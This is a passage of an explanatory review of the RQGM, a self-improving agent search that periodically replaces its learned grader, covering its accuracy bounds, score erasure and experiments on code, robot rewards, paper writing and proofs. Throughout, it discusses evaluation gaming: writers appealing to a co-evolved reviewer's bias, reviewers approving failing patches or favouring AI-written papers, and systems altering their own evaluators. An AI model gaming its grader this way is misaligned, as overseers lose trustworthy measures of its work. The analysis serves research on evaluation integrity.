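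At any moment, a frozen copy of one reviewer judges all the writers. Iacob and colleagues call the period in which it stays in use an epoch. The search works as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the starting reviewer.
2. Pick a workspace and either have its meta agent make a modified copy or test one of its agents.
3. To test a writer, have it write a paper and record whether the frozen reviewer accepts it. To test a reviewer, give it a paper from the anchor and record whether its verdict matches the conference's decision.
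4. At each checkpoint, compare the frozen reviewer with the reviewers in the archive by their results on the anchor.
5. If a challenger has a higher score, freeze a copy of it and erase every result that depended on the old reviewer. If there is a tie, keep the old one.

A reviewer in a workspace has no influence on any writer's score until it wins at a checkpoint.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy instead of the raw percentage. Given the reviewer's results so far, its true accuracy has a 95% chance of being higher than this estimate. A reviewer with 40 correct verdicts out of 50 gets an estimate of about 69%, while a challenger with 9 out of 10 gets 64%. The challenger does not take over, despite its higher raw percentage, because 10 verdicts are too little evidence.

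The meta agent may rewrite its own instructions and tools as well as every writer and reviewer, but it cannot change the anchor's labels, the replacement rule, or the software that runs the tests and stores the results. The researchers also set the data splits, the underlying model, the budget and the dates of the checkpoints. The meta agent sees results on training examples, but never the validation results that determine which workspaces reproduce and which reviewer wins.

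Even a frozen grader can change during an epoch if it calls a commercial language model and the provider updates that model. Iacob and colleagues list this among their limitations.

### How much a replacement can lose

A challenger may win because of a lucky estimate. The loss from such a mistake has a simple limit. Let Q be a grader's accuracy on the complete anchor and b the estimate of it, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than η. The checkpoint chooses the candidate with the highest b. Then

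Q(chosen) ≥ b(chosen) − η ≥ b(best) − η ≥ Q(best) − 2η,

where "best" is the candidate that is truly the most accurate. The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the chosen grader has the highest estimate. The old grader is also a candidate, so the best candidate is at least as accurate as the old grader. A replacement can therefore lose at most 2η.

Suppose η is 5 points and the old grader is right 80% of the time. Its estimated accuracy could be as low as 75%. A challenger that is right 71% of the time could have an estimate of 76% and replace it, lowering accuracy by 9 points. A challenger that is right 70% of the time could at best tie at 75%, and the old grader wins ties. The loss therefore stays below 10 points.

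These losses do not accumulate if the estimates stay the same, because each new grader has a higher estimate than the one before. Even after many replacements, the last grader can be at most 10 points less accurate than the first. But if new test results change the estimates between checkpoints, the losses can accumulate. In one coding experiment, the search made 11 replacements but promoted only seven new reviewers, so the other four restored a reviewer that had already been replaced. This could not happen with exact scores, because each replacement would have to be more accurate than the reviewer before it.

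The limit also applies only to accuracy on the anchor. The anchor for papers had 100 examples, so a reviewer that is right about 80% of papers in general could easily score 4 points higher or lower on it. This makes 5 points an optimistic estimate of the error on new papers. The cautious estimates are also less reliable over a long search. If each has a 5% chance of being too high, the probability that all 11 selections are sound is only guaranteed to be at least 45% (1 − 11 × 0.05).

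This argument does not guarantee that the writers will get better. Within an epoch, improving the writers is an ordinary search with a fixed grader, and the theory behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine applies, but changing the grader changes the goal of the search.

### Erasing old scores

Suppose the old reviewer accepted 72 of a writer's 90 papers, and the new reviewer accepts 4 of the next 10. If the search erases the old verdicts, the writer's score falls from 80% to 40%. If it keeps them, the score falls only to 76%, so the new reviewer has hardly any effect.

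Replacing a grader erases only that grader's verdicts on agents. If an agent has 40 results from software tests and 20 verdicts from a code reviewer, replacing the reviewer removes the 20 verdicts and leaves the test results. The archive, its family tree, and the graders' results on the anchor also remain.

Iacob and colleagues tested erasure by comparing how agents ranked before and after the grader was replaced. Their measure is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In a control run that kept old scores, the measure never fell below 0.90. With erasure, it settled well below 1 and did not recover as new results came in. The strongest lineage still survived, so the search did not start over.

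The control shows that a new grader needs erasure to influence the search, as expected from the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is better. The final reviewers scored 95.0% on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points.

Erasure also creates work, because the search has to judge agents again. It does this only when it returns to an agent, and it can give stored papers to the new reviewer without asking the writer for new ones. To limit the total, the RQGM puts its checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. A checkpoint after c evaluations can erase at most c results. If a run has B evaluations and its last checkpoint comes after 2^q of them, the total number of re-scorings is at most

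1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^q < 2 × 2^q ≤ 2B.

The main runs had a budget of B = 12,288 evaluations, so the last checkpoint came after 8,192 and the total across all checkpoints could not exceed 16,383. A checkpoint after every evaluation could have raised that total to as much as 75.5 million. If each checkpoint comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the previous one, the limit is ρB/(ρ − 1), so tripling the number each time would reduce it to 1.5B.

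The drawback is that a flawed grader chosen late in the run stays in use the longest. The grader chosen after 8,192 evaluations is kept for the remaining third of the run, even if its flaws become obvious soon afterward.

Evaluation is still expensive. Testing agents on validation tasks used 65 to 69% of the tokens in the three main searches that ran on GPT-5.5. The University of Cambridge reports that, for paper reviewing, running the tested agents on a cheaper model and keeping GPT-5.5 for the meta agent cut the cost by a factor of 13 with similar performance.

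### Adding a code reviewer to software tests

Coding already has a reliable grader, the test suite. Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer that reads each proposed code change, or patch, and accepts or rejects it. They compared the RQGM with HGM-H, a version of Hyperagents that uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search rule and never replaces its grader.

Their most recent test used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from 91 code repositories. They kept all tasks from the same repository in the same split, which left 28 tasks for the final test. The searches ran on GPT-6 Astra, and the table shows results at three reasoning-effort settings.

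| Coding agent | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQGM | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 85.7% (24) | 85.7% (24) |
| HGM-H | 75.0% (21) | 78.6% (22) | 82.1% (23) |
| Standard harness, average of four attempts | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |

The RQGM leads HGM-H by two tasks at low and medium effort and by one at high effort. With 28 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, and each method was searched with only once. The RQGM also used 587 million tokens before it produced its best coder, 37% more than HGM-H.

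The reviewers' verdicts make it doubtful that a better grader caused the gain. The search promoted three reviewers before it created the winning coder, and the anchor score rose each time. Yet these three accepted 40 of the 41 failing patches they judged and about 96% of the passing ones, so their verdicts gave almost no information about which patches worked.

Only the last reviewer could tell failing patches from passing ones. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. It also accepted far fewer of the passing patches, 47% instead of 89%. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), Iacob describes the intended process: "As the agent gets better, the evaluation also gets harder." On DeepSWE, however, the best coder already existed when the evaluation got harder.

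The reviewer may also have helped because trying to write a good one gave the meta agent ideas that improved the coder. The first edit in the winning lineage improved both the reviewer and the coder's working instructions, and 83% of the accepted code changes in this search affected shared code or both roles. But chance could equally explain the difference of two tasks.

The Polyglot results are similar but rest on more tasks. The RQGM's agent solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%) and HGM-H's solved 116 (69.9%). The RQGM needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to pass HGM-H's result, because a reviewer's verdict takes one model call, while testing a coder means running it through a whole task. The token saving is larger than the difference in skill, but it again comes from one pair of searches, and on DeepSWE HGM-H needed fewer tokens.

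### Obstacles for a walking robot

The same method can change the tasks while people keep control of the grader. Iacob and colleagues applied it to the *Hyperagents* experiment in which an agent writes reward functions to train a four-legged robot. The search begins with two episodes of ordinary walking. After 20 evaluations it adds two episodes with an obstacle 2 meters ahead, made of two half-meter-wide slabs that meet in a corner. After 50 evaluations it adds two more episodes with slabs twice as wide.

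The robot cannot see the obstacle and has to react to being stuck. Stalling or backing away lowers the score. The simpler episodes remain in the set, so agents still have to train a robot that walks properly.

Five searches with this curriculum used an average of 53.8 million tokens each, compared with 48.3 million for five searches with walking alone, but trained fewer robots, 291 instead of 325. At the end, each search's best agent wrote six reward functions for jumping, a task not used in the search. People wrote the obstacle schedule and the scoring rule in advance, so this experiment is about harder tasks, not learned graders.

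### Teaching the reviewer to reject AI-written papers

The anchor for paper reviewing contained only papers by people, but during the search the reviewers judged papers by language models. The reviewer that HGM-H evolved accepted 45% of human papers and between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the writer. As reported earlier, it accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones.

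Nobody had labelled the AI-written papers, so the anchor could neither confirm that this was self-preference nor correct it.

Iacob and colleagues responded with an adversarial pool. When a reviewer loses its place, the AI-written papers it had accepted go into the pool, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. The team rebuilds the pool at each replacement. With a pool, a reviewer's score becomes

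score = ½ × (share of good human papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of poor human papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of pool papers rejected),

where "good" and "poor" mean that the conference accepted or rejected the paper. A reviewer that rejects everything gets 0.5, as does one that accepts everything, so neither extreme is a winning strategy.

Suppose one reviewer accepts 80% of the good papers, rejects 90% of the poor ones and rejects 20% of the pool. Its score is 0.40 + 0.225 + 0.05 = 0.675. A harsher reviewer accepts only 70% of the good papers, also rejects 90% of the poor ones and rejects 75% of the pool. It scores about 0.76 and replaces the first, although it is less accurate on human papers.

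In the experiment, one of the RQGM's reviewers matched 84% of the decisions on 100 held-out human-written papers before the pool took effect. The reviewer selected with the pool matched 80%. Half the papers were good by the conference's standard, so the published figures imply that the number of good papers rejected rose from 12 to 19, while the number of poor papers accepted fell from 4 to 1.

The new reviewer's instructions list several conditions that a paper must meet and include the warning "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." The search had produced this wording early on. The pool changed which lineage of reviewers won.

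The pool counts the old reviewer's acceptance of any AI-written paper as a mistake. This is a reasonable correction while the papers are mostly weak, but it would penalize a reviewer for recognizing a good one. The pool also weakens the guarantee, because the standard now changes as the pool does. Up to a quarter of the score can change between epochs, in addition to the loss of 2η.

### Whether the papers got better

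To compare writers, Iacob and colleagues had each one write 100 papers and gave the papers to four AI reviewers. The table also shows how those reviewers did on the 100 human papers. It includes two RQGM writers, one found using about as many tokens as the HGM-H writer and the best one from the whole search, which took five times as many.

| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted | HGM-H writer accepted | RQGM writer, similar cost | RQGM writer, best found |
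|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's prompt | 63% | 13% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published DGM-H reviewer | 73% | 25% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| HGM-H reviewer | 88% | 45% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| RQGM reviewer, with pool | 80% | 32% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average of all four | – | – | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Average without the RQGM reviewer | – | – | 25.7% | 42.0% | 43.7% |

The best RQGM writer's papers were accepted 1.86 times as often as the HGM-H writer's. One of the four judges came from RQGM's own search, and excluding it lowers the ratio to 1.70. The other three judges all preferred the RQGM writer's papers too, so the gain doesn't come only from the writer pleasing the reviewer it evolved with.

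The judges could still share a bias, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) show in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* how that would inflate a result. If the search raises scores by 20 points by appealing to a bias in its own reviewer, and the outside judges share half of that bias, they will overstate the true gain by 10 points. All four judges here are language models reading text, and no human expert scored the papers. Each writer worked from the title and abstract of an existing paper, so a judge could assess whether the resulting paper was convincing but not whether any reported experiment had taken place.

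Some of the improvement also came from simple repairs. The winning lineage included changes that instructed the writer to aim for a longer paper, let it continue when it reached its output limit, and recovered papers the software had failed to read properly. These changes are useful but do not require a better reviewer.

The table also only partly supports the claim that the pool made the reviewer equally strict with people and machines. The reviewer accepted 29% and 31% of the RQGM writers' papers, close to its 32% for human papers, but only 10% of the HGM-H writer's. The most accurate reviewer on human papers was still HGM-H's, which had evolved without the grader in use ever being replaced.

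The best argument for changing the reviewer comes from a smaller experiment with a Nemotron model. When the reviewer stayed fixed throughout, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. Replacing the reviewer avoided this, but that doesn't show that the later distinctions were correct.

### Writing and marking proofs

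Proofs are easier to judge because the grader has a reference solution and marking guidelines. The anchor was a set of proofs that human experts had marked from 0 to 7. During the search, a proof counted as a success only if the frozen grader gave it full marks. The final test had 20 Olympiad problems, and three graders marked each proof. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Prover | Average mark, three graders | Average without the RQGM's grader | Full marks, three graders |
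|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system for the 2025 Olympiad | 4.07 ± 0.42 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| RQGM, best found | 4.33 ± 0.41 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

The RQGM's prover appears to beat the hand-built system when all three graders are counted, but the two systems are level when the grader that evolved alongside the prover is excluded. That grader gave full marks to 12 of the prover's 20 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. Each grader gave full marks to 11 of the hand-built system's proofs.

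The RQGM's prover still leads HGM-H's by 0.43 marks on the two independent graders, but this is about one standard error. That standard error is probably too small, because three graders marking the same 20 proofs do not provide 60 independent results. The RQGM also used 88.0 million tokens to reach its best prover, four times as many as HGM-H. An RQGM prover found after 37.9 million tokens had an average mark of 3.73, the same as HGM-H's prover.

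Another experiment isolates the replacement of graders more directly, using a different model and a smaller budget of 1,024 evaluations. The graders marked 548 proofs that people had also marked, again from 20 problems. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Prover's average mark | Grader's agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Full RQGM | 3.60 [2.55, 4.67] | 67.3% [57.6, 76.9] |
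| No adversarial pool | 3.14 [2.13, 4.20] | 58.8% [47.6, 69.8] |
| No replacement | 2.64 [1.74, 3.55] | 56.0% [44.7, 67.2] |
| Control: graders evolve, but a fixed one guides the search | 3.05 [2.11, 4.04] | 65.7% [55.9, 75.1] |

The full system came first on both measures, but all the intervals overlap. The last two versions both kept one grader throughout, yet they differ by 0.41 marks and almost 10 points of agreement, which shows how much results can vary. The evidence favors replacing the grader but doesn't establish that it helps.

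None of these comparisons tests whether the RQGM's meta agents became better at producing improvements. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that both the RQGM and the system it was compared with had editable meta agents, so the comparison tests only the effect of changing the grader.

### What an anchor leaves open

The anchor can check a grader only on the kinds of work it contains. An anchor of human papers did not show how a reviewer would treat AI-written ones. On DeepSWE, the anchor contained AI-written patches, but they came from other models, and the rejected ones passed 91% of their tests on average. The first promoted reviewers scored better on the anchor than the starting reviewer but still approved the coder's failures. Labelling a sample of the agents' latest work at each checkpoint would help, as it does when developers retrain reward models on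 new human preferences. The anchor would then no longer be fixed, so every candidate would have to be tested on the new examples too.

Like any reused test set, the anchor becomes less reliable the more it is used to select reviewers. With 12,288 evaluations, the archive can grow to about 280 workspaces, each with its own reviewer. If all 280 reviewers were right 80% of the time, the top scorer could still reach about 91% on the same 100 papers by luck. The cautious estimate lowers the scores of reviewers with few evaluations, but it doesn't correct for the number of candidates. The 100 test papers that the search never used are a more trustworthy measure, and on those the RQGM's reviewers did no better than HGM-H's.

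Even with a better grader, the old and new writers have scores from different reviewers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the RQGM's fixed reference makes the graders comparable, but not the work they grade. To compare the writers, the researchers can have one reviewer judge both, or use an outside panel, as they did here. But if the panel is also used to choose the winner, it becomes a validation set.

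An imperfect fixed reference is still better than none. *VeriEvolve* (2026) lists other systems that change their evaluation but keep an outside check, such as a formal proof checker. However, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 14 studies of recursive self-improvement in which a system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of them reported no fixed external reference for those changes.

The anchor's standard still limits how good a reviewer can become, because one that learned to predict conference decisions perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. The University of Cambridge team wants to use the anchor as a guardrail and add richer objectives, with the adversarial pool as a first small example. In that experiment, three-quarters of a reviewer's score still came from human decisions. Each new objective without trusted labels would reduce that share and weaken the anchor's ability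 to stop a grader from drifting.
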